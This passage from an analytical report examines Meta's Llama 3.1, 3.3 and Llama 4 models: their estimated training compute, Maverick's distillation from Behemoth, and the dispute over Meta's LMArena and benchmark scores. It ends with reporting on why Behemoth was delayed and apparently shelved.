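One is saturation. In the S-shaped curve that links log-likelihood to accuracy, the same improvement in the model adds fewer points near the top. On a four-option test where guessing scores 25%, a model that starts at the middle of the curve and moves one equal step along it with each tenfold increase in compute would go from 62.5% to 80%, then 91%, then 96%, with gains of about 17, 11 and 5 points. Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the ceiling further.

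Saturation does not fully explain the smaller gains. MMLU-Pro leaves more room for improvement than MMLU, and the 405B model's lead over the 70B model is larger there, at 6.9 points compared with 3.7. But the gain per tenfold increase in compute still fell by more than half on MMLU-Pro. It also fell on GPQA, where the 405B model got only about half the questions right.

Another problem with the comparison is that the small models were trained on far more tokens per parameter than is optimal for their compute, about 1,900 for the 8B model and 210 for the 70B model. By Meta's formula, with α at 0.538, the optimal model for the 8B's compute budget has about 60 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens. The optimal model for the 70B's budget has about 170 billion parameters.

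The 8B model is much weaker than a model trained with the same compute could have been, because Meta wanted one that was cheap to run. Part of the large gain from 8B to 70B came from a better split of compute between model size and training data. The 70B model was already closer to the optimal split, so improving it could add less in the step to 405B. The three models' scores therefore exaggerate how quickly returns to compute fell.

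Post-training also narrowed the gaps. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones, and it reports that training on data from a larger model significantly improved the 8B and 70B models at coding. Training the 405B model on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. The smaller models' scores therefore include some benefit from the 405B's compute, but the size of that benefit is unknown because Meta has not published scores for versions trained without it.

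Small models also gained more from specialised training. In one experiment, Meta used the training questions from MATH and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, during annealing. The 8B model's scores on held-out questions rose by 6.4% on MATH and 24.0% on GSM8K, while the 405B model's barely changed. Meta left such questions out of the released models' annealing data.

Some differences are also too small to mean much. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the 405B model's 8.5-point lead over the 70B is about 14 tasks. Results can also change with the choice of questions. The 405B model led the 70B by 4.4 points on GPQA in July 2024, but by only 1 point, or two questions, in Meta's later figures for Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions.

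Comparisons with other developers' models are even harder to interpret. The 405B model beat GPT-4 on all five tests, but Meta tested a later version than the one OpenAI released in March 2023, so Epoch AI's compute estimate for the original may not apply. The 70B model also beat that later version on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, with less than a third of the compute estimated for the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the 405B model on GPQA and slightly worse on MATH, with about the same estimated compute.

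NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B makes a cleaner comparison because its compute is well documented. Its training took almost three times as much compute as Llama 3.1 70B's, yet it scored lower in Meta's tests, with 82.6% on MMLU, 62.7% on MMLU-Pro and 73.2% on HumanEval. On MATH it scored 41.1%, against the 70B model's 68.0%. Differences in data and post-training outweighed the difference in compute. This is also a reason for caution when Epoch AI infers undisclosed compute from benchmark scores.

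### Llama 3.3 70B

On 6 December 2024, less than five months after the 405B model came out, Meta released Llama 3.3 70B. Meta claimed "similar performance to Llama 3.1 405B" at a cost low enough for a developer's own workstation (Willison, 2024). It also said that the new model answered prompts nearly five times more cheaply, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases efficiency-optimized Llama 3.3 70B large language model* (2024). That is plausible, since the 405B model uses almost six times as many parameters for each token.

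Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, credited "the latest advancements in post-training techniques" for Llama 3.3 70B's performance, according to APH Networks' *Meta unveils a new, more efficient Llama model*. Meta seems to have put little or no new compute into pre-training the model. The model card on Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page lists more than 15 trillion pre-training tokens and a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, both the same as for Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's copy of the card lists 7.0 million GPU-hours, and Meta's earlier total for the 8B and 70B models is consistent with a figure of about that size for the 70B model.

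Some of these numbers may have been copied. Llama 3.3 70B's card on Hugging Face puts total training emissions at 11,390 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, more than Meta reported for the 405B run alone, while NVIDIA's copy of the card lists 2,040 tonnes. The larger figure fits the whole Llama 3.1 family. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry reports no published base model. That model, the version before post-training, would have shown whether Meta had pre-trained a new one.

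An independent guide also titled *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* reproduces Meta's comparison of the new model with the older ones, in percent:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (with step-by-step reasoning) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
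| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| BFCL v2 (using software tools) | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Meta's claim holds for some abilities but not others. The new 70B model passed the 405B model on MATH and IFEval and nearly caught up on HumanEval. It made no progress on MMLU, closed only about a third of the gap on MMLU-Pro and still trailed on tool use. One likely explanation is that MMLU and MMLU-Pro depend more on knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pre-training and a larger model has more room to store. Post-training can more easily teach a model to work through a problem or follow a requested format.

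Independent tests support Meta's scores for Llama 3.3 70B. LLMBase's *Meta* page lists results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which measured 49.8% on GPQA, 71.3% on MMLU-Pro and 77.3% on a 500-question version of MATH, all within 2.5 points of Meta's figures. The page lists results only for Llama 3.3 70B, so they can't be used to check the claim that the two models perform similarly.

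The same list shows that a test can be too hard to measure progress, as well as too easy. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 3.0% on the hard version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. On tests like these, even a much better model may score only a point or two higher.

Llama 3.3 70B does not show that the 405B model's extra compute was wasted. Meta may have used the 405B model to write some of Llama 3.3's post-training data, as it had for Llama 3.1, but it has not documented that data. Llama 3.3 also used post-training methods from December, while the 405B model used those from July. Meta did not release a 405B version of Llama 3.3, which would have shown how much the newer methods could improve the larger model.

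## Llama 4 Scout and Maverick: the released models and their disputed scores

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two mixture-of-experts models. Llama 3.1 had used a dense design. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains the change by saying that a mixture-of-experts model is better than a dense one trained with the same compute. Meta also previewed Behemoth that day, which was still in training and had served as Maverick's teacher.

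### Size and training compute

Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout has 16 experts and 109 billion parameters in total, while Maverick has 128 experts and 400 billion. Maverick alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token goes to a shared expert and to one of the 128 other experts.

Meta disclosed much less about these runs than about Llama 3.1 405B. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, gives Meta no points for disclosing training compute. It found no FLOP total, chip count or calendar duration for the runs. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, does list training tokens and GPU-hours, which are enough to estimate the compute.

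| | Scout | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | about 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Compute from the formula (FLOP) | 4.1×10^24 | 2.2×10^24 | 6.3×10^24 | 3.8×10^25 |
| H100 GPU-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | about 7.0 million | 30.84 million |
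| Implied average speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | 227 | 262 | about 250 | 342 |

Training Scout took about two-thirds as much compute as training Llama 3.1 70B, and Maverick took a little over a third as much. Maverick's compute was one-seventeenth of the 405B model's. In 2026, Meta used Maverick as the baseline when it claimed that its newer model, Muse Spark, was far more efficient.

The GPU-hours support these totals. Scout's and Maverick's chips averaged well below the 405B run's 342 TFLOP/s, but the 70B run was about as slow. At the 405B run's average, the totals would be 6.2×10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.9×10^24 FLOP for Maverick. Some of the difference may be computation that the formula leaves out, such as processing images or comparing tokens in very long sequences. Meta trained Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

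Meta's announcement gives an overall data mixture of "more than 30 trillion tokens", which matches neither Scout's nor Maverick's token count on the model card. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as the announcement, notes that the figure appears where Meta describes Behemoth's training and says it should not replace the card's counts.

All of this covers pre-training only. Meta had avoided complex reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1, but it made reinforcement learning central to Llama 4's post-training, with light fine-tuning on example answers before it and light DPO after it. Meta had found that heavy use of the two simpler methods made the model explore less during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics. It also removed more than half of its fine-tuning examples because they were too easy. Meta published no compute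 figure for any of this work.

### Distillation from Behemoth

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the token that actually comes next in the text, called the hard target. In distillation, it also learns from a soft target, which is a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the hard target is only "Canberra", while the soft target might also give "Sydney" a small probability and "banana" almost none. Each token therefore carries more information about the language and the world.

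Meta trained Maverick on both kinds of target, with a loss function that changed their relative weight during the run. It did not publish the formula or say which way the weight shifted. Changing the weight would make sense because Behemoth, the teacher, was still training, and its early predictions would have been poor.

Generating soft targets with a large teacher model takes a lot of compute. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, so at 2 FLOP per parameter, a forward pass takes about 5.8×10^11 FLOP per token. Training Maverick on the same token, forward and backward, takes about 1.0×10^11 FLOP. Running new Behemoth forward passes over all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens would have taken about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, more than five times as much as training Maverick.

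Meta avoided most of this compute through codistillation. Behemoth had to make a forward pass over its own training text anyway, so Meta reused those predictions as soft targets for most of Maverick's training data. For text that Behemoth had not processed, Meta ran extra forward passes, and each trillion tokens would take about a quarter as much compute as Maverick's entire training. Maverick's GPU-hours seem to leave little room for these passes. Even at the 405B run's average speed, the spare GPU-hours would be enough for only about 1.2 trillion tokens, so either Meta added little new text or it counted the extra passes elsewhere.

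Maverick's 2.2×10^24 FLOP is therefore the compute Meta needed to train it once Behemoth's run was under way. A company without such a teacher could not expect to get the same model from the same compute. But counting all of Behemoth's training compute toward Maverick would overstate the total, because Meta also intended Behemoth to be a model in its own right.

Under EU law, the European Commission counts a distilled model's training compute together with that of the original model. Maverick's total could therefore be several times the 10^25 FLOP threshold, although its own training used less than a quarter of that amount. Meta's licence does not grant people or companies based in the EU rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, though they may use products that contain them.

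It is less clear how much Scout owes to Behemoth. The announcement credits distillation for both models but describes the method only for Maverick.

### Meta's own scores

The model card compares the new models with Llama 3.1 before post-training, so differences in post-training do not affect the comparison. The scores are in percent. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

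| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.3 | 85.2 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.8 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 53.5 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| MBPP | 66.4 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| TydiQA | 29.9 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 31.7 |

Maverick beat the 405B model on four of the five tests with about 6% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train its teacher model. The gap was wider after post-training. Meta reported GPQA Diamond scores of 69.8% for Maverick and 49.0% for the 405B model.

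Maverick also beat Scout on all of these tests, although Scout took nearly twice as much compute to train and has the same number of active parameters. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters, which gives it more room to store knowledge, and it was trained on Behemoth's soft targets. Meta did not separate the two effects.

### The Arena score

Meta also announced that Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

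The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, a different model from the one people could download. It did not explain how the two differed. After testers noticed that Maverick did much worse elsewhere, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

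LMArena then added the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The fall in rank overstates the difference, because many models had nearly the same score and some well-regarded ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also ranked below older systems. Still, Meta had advertised the second-place model's rating when it released a different, weaker one.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". Meta replied that it had tried out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

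### Independent tests

Tests of the released models gave results between Meta's claims and the harshest reactions. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists 67% for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, close to the 69.8% Meta reported, and 51% for the 405B model. On the hardest problems in MATH, Maverick scored 73% and the 405B model 50%. Maverick's lead was much smaller on less familiar tests. It scored 28% to the 405B model's 23% on SimpleBench, which has trick questions about everyday situations, and 24% to 21% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

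Maverick scored 16% on Aider Polyglot, a test of coding in several programming languages, while an OpenAI model from the same month scored 32%. Maverick also scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, and 0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The OpenAI model had the same two ARC-AGI scores, so these results, which critics emphasized, are little evidence that Maverick was unusually weak.

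Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which harder tests carry more information. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128 and ranked second of 67 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. Scout also scores 128, but by April 2025 that ranked only 22nd of 100, according to *Llama 4 Scout*. Maverick's 132 ranked 15th of 101.

Scout thus equalled the 405B model with about a ninth of the compute, and Maverick, released a little over eight months after the 405B model, scored 4 points higher. That is close to the pace of about 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models were advancing by 14 points a year, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released days before Llama 4, had reached 144.6. Much of Meta's gap to the leaders came from releasing no reasoning model. More pre-training compute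 might have narrowed the gap, but the scores of Scout and Maverick don't show by how much.

Other testers also found Maverick competitive but behind DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model that Meta had claimed to match in reasoning and coding. Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) gives Maverick an average accuracy of 67.0%, against 69.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.7% for DeepSeek V3. Maverick ranked best there on MMMU Pro, MGSM, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, all of which appear in Meta's own results table. Meta may have chosen to publish the tests that suited its model or tuned the model with those tests in mind, and the rankings don't show which.

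The models did worst on long documents. Scout's main selling point was its context window of 10 million tokens. The Decoder reports that on Fiction.live's questions about 120,000-token stories, which require more than finding one fact, Scout scored 15.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%.

### The accusations and Meta's replies

Critics accused Meta of two things, and the evidence for them is not equally strong. One accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmark questions. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle denied this, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that," and blamed the uneven results on early mistakes by the services running the models.

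Results from one tester, Artificial Analysis, give him limited support. It first scored Scout at 36 on its index, then at 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. A grading fault can therefore explain much of Scout's low score but almost none of Maverick's.

The other accusation was that Meta used special versions of its models to get higher scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using unreleased versions fine-tuned for particular tasks.

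LeCun was senior enough to know, but he was not closely involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts that he says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and that he was leaving to found a company on the premise that such models are a dead end. His account fits the Arena episode, which Meta never denied, but it does not support the charge of training on test questions. When outsiders tested the released Maverick on GPQA Diamond, its score came within three points of Meta's figure.

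LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

### Inferring Behemoth's quality

Outsiders have never tested Behemoth, so Maverick, its student, is the closest thing to public evidence about it, and that evidence is weak. Maverick has a seventeenth of Behemoth's active parameters, and a small model can learn only part of what a large one has learned. Behemoth was also still in training when Maverick learned from it. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation but no scores for a Maverick trained without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much Behemoth contributed.

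Meta trained both released models with less compute than Llama 3.1 70B, and by most measures they were better than the 70B model, so the disappointment over Llama 4 also doesn't show that extra compute had stopped improving models. Comparing Behemoth with the 405B model would test the value of scale, but Meta has published only its own scores for Behemoth.

The Arena episode affects how much weight those scores deserve. The gap between second place and 32nd came to light because LMArena could test the weights Meta released, but Meta has not released Behemoth's weights, so it can't be tested the same way.

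## Llama 4 Behemoth: the announced run and its estimated compute

Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while the model was still in training. It didn't disclose the total training compute but published most of the numbers needed to estimate it. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts and nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. Meta pre-trained it on 32,000 GPUs using 8-bit numbers and reached 390 TFLOP/s per GPU. The GPUs were almost certainly H100s, the chips Meta used for Scout and Maverick. Meta also wrote that its "overall data mixture for training" held more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, over twice as much as for Llama 3.

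Meta used a technique it calls MetaP to choose training settings such as the size of the updates in each layer. Meta found that the settings still worked when it changed the model's width and depth, the batch size or the number of training tokens. Salpekar and colleagues say it is standard practice to tune on small models and apply the best recipe directly at full scale, because almost no company can repeat a full-scale run for comparison.

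### The estimate and its weak point

With 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives:

6 × 288×10^9 × 30×10^12 ≈ 5.2×10^25 FLOP

This estimate is about 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth has fewer active parameters than the 405B model but, on this assumption, saw almost twice as many tokens. At 390 TFLOP/s each, 32,000 chips deliver about 1.25×10^19 FLOP/s, so the run would take 48 days without interruption.

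Epoch AI reaches the same figure from the same inputs. It labels the figure "high-precision" because it is calculated from a parameter count and a dataset size, but calls it preliminary because Behemoth was still in training.

The token count is the weak point of the estimate. Meta gave 30 trillion as an overall figure in a passage about all the Llama 4 models, right after a sentence about Behemoth. It could be Behemoth's own total or the size of a shared pool of data from which each model drew a different amount. Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the models did not all train on 30 trillion. *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025), a set of slides by a Meta researcher, repeats the 30 trillion figure for Llama 4 without naming a model.

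The estimate moves in proportion to the token count:

| Tokens seen by Behemoth | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B | Days at the stated speed, without stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 3.5×10^25 | 0.9 | 32 |
| 30 trillion | 5.2×10^25 | 1.4 | 48 |
| 40 trillion | 6.9×10^25 | 1.8 | 64 |

If Behemoth had been trained on only 22 trillion tokens, as Maverick was, its training compute would have been almost the same as the 405B model's. The claim that Meta's training compute grew between the two models therefore depends on how one interprets a single sentence.

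Distillation gives a rough lower limit on Behemoth's training compute. Meta reused forward passes from Behemoth's training for most of Maverick's training data, so Behemoth must have processed more than 11 trillion tokens, which takes at least 1.9×10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a model of Behemoth's size passes after about 6 trillion tokens.

The true total could also be higher than 5.2×10^25. Meta wrote "more than" 30 trillion, and it followed pre-training with what it calls mid-training, a further stage on specialised data, including very long documents. Meta didn't say whether the 30 trillion covers that stage, or how much training remained in April.

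### A check from the failure record

The interruptions that Meta's engineers logged on a later 32,000-GPU job offer a second way to estimate the compute. Salpekar and colleagues do not name the model, but they describe a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, which fits Behemoth but not the smaller Llama 4 models.

Their list of causes adds up to 678 interruptions, and they report a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, this implies a job of about 74 days, or 57 million GPU-hours, compared with 31 million for the 405B run.

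The job spent about 96% of its time on useful training. If its chips ran at 390 TFLOP/s throughout, they completed 7.6×10^25 FLOP, enough for Behemoth to process 44 trillion tokens. But their average speed may have been lower, because developers tend to quote the speed of a run that is going well. The 405B model's chips reached 400 TFLOP/s but averaged 342 over the whole run.

If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its chips would have averaged about 250 TFLOP/s each, close to the averages for Scout (227) and Maverick (262). At 20 trillion tokens, they would have averaged only 170. The record therefore fits 30 trillion tokens or somewhat more, and makes 20 trillion look unlikely. This is weak evidence, though, because Salpekar and colleagues call the job "recurring", so their count may cover several runs.

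### Eight-bit arithmetic

A chip can store the same number in more or fewer bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but they let the chip multiply more numbers at once and move less data. The H100's peak speed is 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,979 TFLOP/s in 8-bit, so Behemoth's 390 TFLOP/s is about 39% of the 16-bit peak but only 20% of the 8-bit peak.

Meta presented Behemoth's 390 teraflops per GPU as a sign of high utilisation. That is fair only relative to the chips' 16-bit peak speed, by which measure utilisation was close to the 405B run's 41%. Behemoth's chips used a format with twice that peak speed, yet each did slightly less arithmetic per second than the chips in the 405B run.

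The most likely reason is that the chips spent much of their time waiting, and faster multiplication does not reduce that time. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the delays Meta encountered in training Llama 4. In its largest cluster, a message takes 7 times as long between two racks in the same section of the network as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings. The chips must also pass tokens to whichever chips hold the right experts, an exchange that a dense model doesn't need. Meta rewrote its communication software to run more of these transfers during computation, which cut the time per training step by up to 12%.

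A later test supports the idea that mixture-of-experts training was part of the problem. Salpekar and colleagues trained a dense model on 98,000 H100s and measured about 450 TFLOP/s per chip. That run also differed from Behemoth's in other ways, so the comparison is loose. Meta has not published Behemoth's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which would show how much the 8-bit format helped.

The number format does not change the compute estimate, because 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications each count as one FLOP, but it matters a great deal when estimating compute from chips and days. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed. Applying that range to the 8-bit peak over 48 days would give 7.9×10^25 to 1.3×10^26 FLOP, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times too high.

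### The cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs

Behemoth's 32,000 GPUs were far fewer than Meta had led investors to expect. On 30 October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was training the Llama 4 models "on a cluster that is bigger than 100k H100s" (Meta, *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). He said the cluster was larger than any he had seen reported elsewhere, and that he expected the smaller models to be ready first, early in 2025.

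Meta (2025) later described emptying five working data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. Behemoth ran on a quarter as many chips, less than a tenth of the 350,000 H100s that Meta had planned to own by the end of 2024.

At Behemoth's speed per chip, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would complete:

100,000 × 3.9×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 3.4×10^26 FLOP

If interruptions took up a tenth of the time, the total would be about 3×10^26 FLOP, nearly six times the estimate for Behemoth and not far below Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 3. The same cluster could have finished Behemoth's pre-training in about 15 days.

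Frequent failures would have reduced that advantage but not eliminated it. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that conventional training at this scale has an effective training time of 44%. At that rate, a 100-day run would complete 1.5×10^26 FLOP, almost three times Behemoth's total.

#### Whether Meta cancelled a larger run

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training compute, inferred from these numbers that Meta had cancelled a run on 100,000 H100s. Nesov reasoned that any larger model would have to wait for Llama 5, since Behemoth was the flagship of Llama 4. Meta has not confirmed this inference.

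Zuckerberg said that Meta was training the Llama 4 "models" on the large cluster, but not that any one model would use all of it, so Meta could have trained several there side by side. Even so, the models it announced would have needed only a small part of the cluster's time. Scout and Maverick together took 7.4 million GPU-hours, and the 32,000-GPU job took about 57 million if the failure record is a fair guide. That total is less than four weeks on 100,000 GPUs, and more than five months passed between the investor call and the announcement. Experiments, post-training and abandoned runs could account for the rest, but Meta has published no breakdown.

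Meta's engineers report larger Llama 4 jobs. Si and colleagues measured memory use during Llama 4 pre-training on 64,000 GPUs and mention "production runs up to 100k GPU". The @Scale conference series listed an August 2025 talk by Meta network engineers as covering the company's "journey and challenges to scale to 100K". ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a third-party summary of a talk on the same subject, describes Llama 4 training that started on 32,000 GPUs and expanded to about 100,000 in the same job.

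This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the large run never started. Meta may have begun a bigger model and dropped it, or moved Behemoth to more chips after April. The largest jobs may also have been short trials. Salpekar and colleagues could run their 98,000-GPU experiment only once and briefly, and were waiting for that many GPUs to become free before repeating it. Moving Behemoth to more chips would have shortened the run but left the estimate based on tokens unchanged.

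#### Whether the model suited its budget

Nesov argued that Behemoth's size suits a budget of about 5×10^25 FLOP, rejecting the idea that it was a mid-sized model that Meta had trained on extra data and made its flagship after a larger run failed. Thirty trillion training tokens is 104 per active parameter for Behemoth, compared with 39 for the 405B model. A mixture-of-experts model needs more data per active parameter because each expert sees only some of the tokens, and Nesov estimated the best ratio for a model of Behemoth's shape at about 120. By the same rough reasoning, the mixture-of-experts design made Behemoth's compute about three times as effective as it would have been in a dense model. Meta claims such an advantage for mixture-of-experts models but has not quantified it.

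A lack of data may have prevented a larger run. With 30 trillion tokens, a 3×10^26 FLOP run would need a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters, six times as many as Behemoth has. Nesov proposed a more balanced plan of training a model with 750 billion active parameters on the same 30 trillion tokens three times.

Nesov's evidence for this came from 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a model trained four times over on a quarter of a dataset reached about the same loss as one trained once on all of it. Those experiments used at most 178 billion tokens of web text. Critics pointed out that Meta's mixture includes public Facebook and Instagram posts, which are more repetitive, and that a lower loss on such text might not make a model more useful. Neither side had results near Behemoth's scale.

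### Post-training

As with the smaller Llama 4 models, Meta gave Behemoth light fine-tuning and then relied on reinforcement learning, this time on a large scale. Meta discarded 95% of its example answers, compared with about half for the smaller models. It reports that this approach produced larger gains in reasoning and coding.

Meta put much of the work into choosing prompts. It had the model attempt each prompt several times, used the success rate to find the hard ones, and made the prompts harder as training went on.

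During reinforcement learning, Meta also removed prompts on which all of the model's attempts got the same score. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score better than the model's usual attempt and weakens those that score worse, so the model learns nothing from such prompts. Removing them, and mixing prompts for different skills in each batch, improved mathematics, reasoning and coding. Meta varied the standing instructions that precede a conversation too, so that the model would keep following instructions while it learned to solve problems.

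The model's size made all this difficult. Reinforcement learning involves several models at once, such as the one in training and another that scores its answers. Meta's older software kept all of them in the memory of the same GPUs. The new software put them on separate GPUs, gave more GPUs to the slower ones, and let them run without waiting for each other. Meta claims that the new software made training about ten times more efficient than in "previous generations", but did not say which system it was comparing against.

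Meta gave no compute figure for reinforcement learning, and the 5.2×10^25 FLOP estimate excludes it. Generating a token with Behemoth takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. Each trillion tokens generated and trained on would therefore add about 2.3×10^24 FLOP, or 4% of pre-training compute. Meta has not published the token count, so "large-scale" reinforcement learning could mean a few per cent more compute or much more.

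### Meta's benchmark claims

Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on "several STEM benchmarks", naming GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 (a 500-question selection from MATH). It also claimed the best results of any non-reasoning model on mathematics, multilingual and image benchmarks.

Meta's comparison excluded reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored higher on tests of this kind. Meta also chose which tests and rival models to show, and nobody outside the company could run the unfinished model to check the scores.

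Even if the scores are accurate, they are weak evidence of how much Behemoth's extra pre-training compute helped. Meta focused Behemoth's reinforcement learning on mathematics, reasoning and coding, and post-training alone can raise mathematics scores substantially, as it seems to have done for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta published scores from before post-training for Scout and Maverick, but not for Behemoth.

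## Why Behemoth was delayed and shelved: the reports and the explanations

Meta made its benchmark claims for Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. Within six weeks, employees were telling reporters that it might not live up to them, and by the end of August Meta had reportedly stopped working on a release. Almost everything known about the delay and shelving comes from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously. Meta has never published an internal score, so outsiders cannot tell how far Behemoth fell short.

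### The slipping release date

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay on 15 May 2025, in an article that Dow Jones, its publisher, also distributed as *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Meta's first internal target for releasing Behemoth was April, at LlamaCon, its first AI conference for developers. It moved the target to June, and then to "fall or later". Nusca (2025) points out in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta never publicly committed to a date.

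The people who spoke to the Journal said engineers were struggling to make Behemoth significantly more capable. They said some staff doubted that it improved on earlier versions enough to justify a release, and others worried that it wouldn't match Meta's public claims about it. The sources also mentioned "training challenges", which the article doesn't explain. Senior executives blamed the team that had built the Llama 4 models and were considering changes to the management of the AI product group.

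"Earlier versions" could mean Llama 3.1 405B or Maverick. If staff meant Llama 3.1 405B, Behemoth was failing to clearly beat a model almost ten months old. If they meant Maverick, they were comparing Behemoth with a much smaller model distilled from it. Behemoth takes about 17 times as much compute as Maverick to generate each token, so it would need a large lead to be worth running.

### The new lab

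On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a staff memo, which Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) prints in full. The organisation combined Meta's language-model, product and research teams with a new group that would build the next generation of models. Its leaders were Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion, and Nat Friedman, who had run the software company GitHub.

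Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about plans for Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and that the new group would try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He didn't mention Behemoth in the memo. Meta has released no new Llama language model since then.

On 14 July, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance, according to Investing.com's *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). The teams working on the model had stopped running new tests after Meta announced its superintelligence lab. Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, which Meta had planned to release openly, and developing a closed model instead. They had made no final decision, and any change needed Zuckerberg's approval. The newspaper attributed its account of these discussions to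 "two people with knowledge of the matter", according to OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*.

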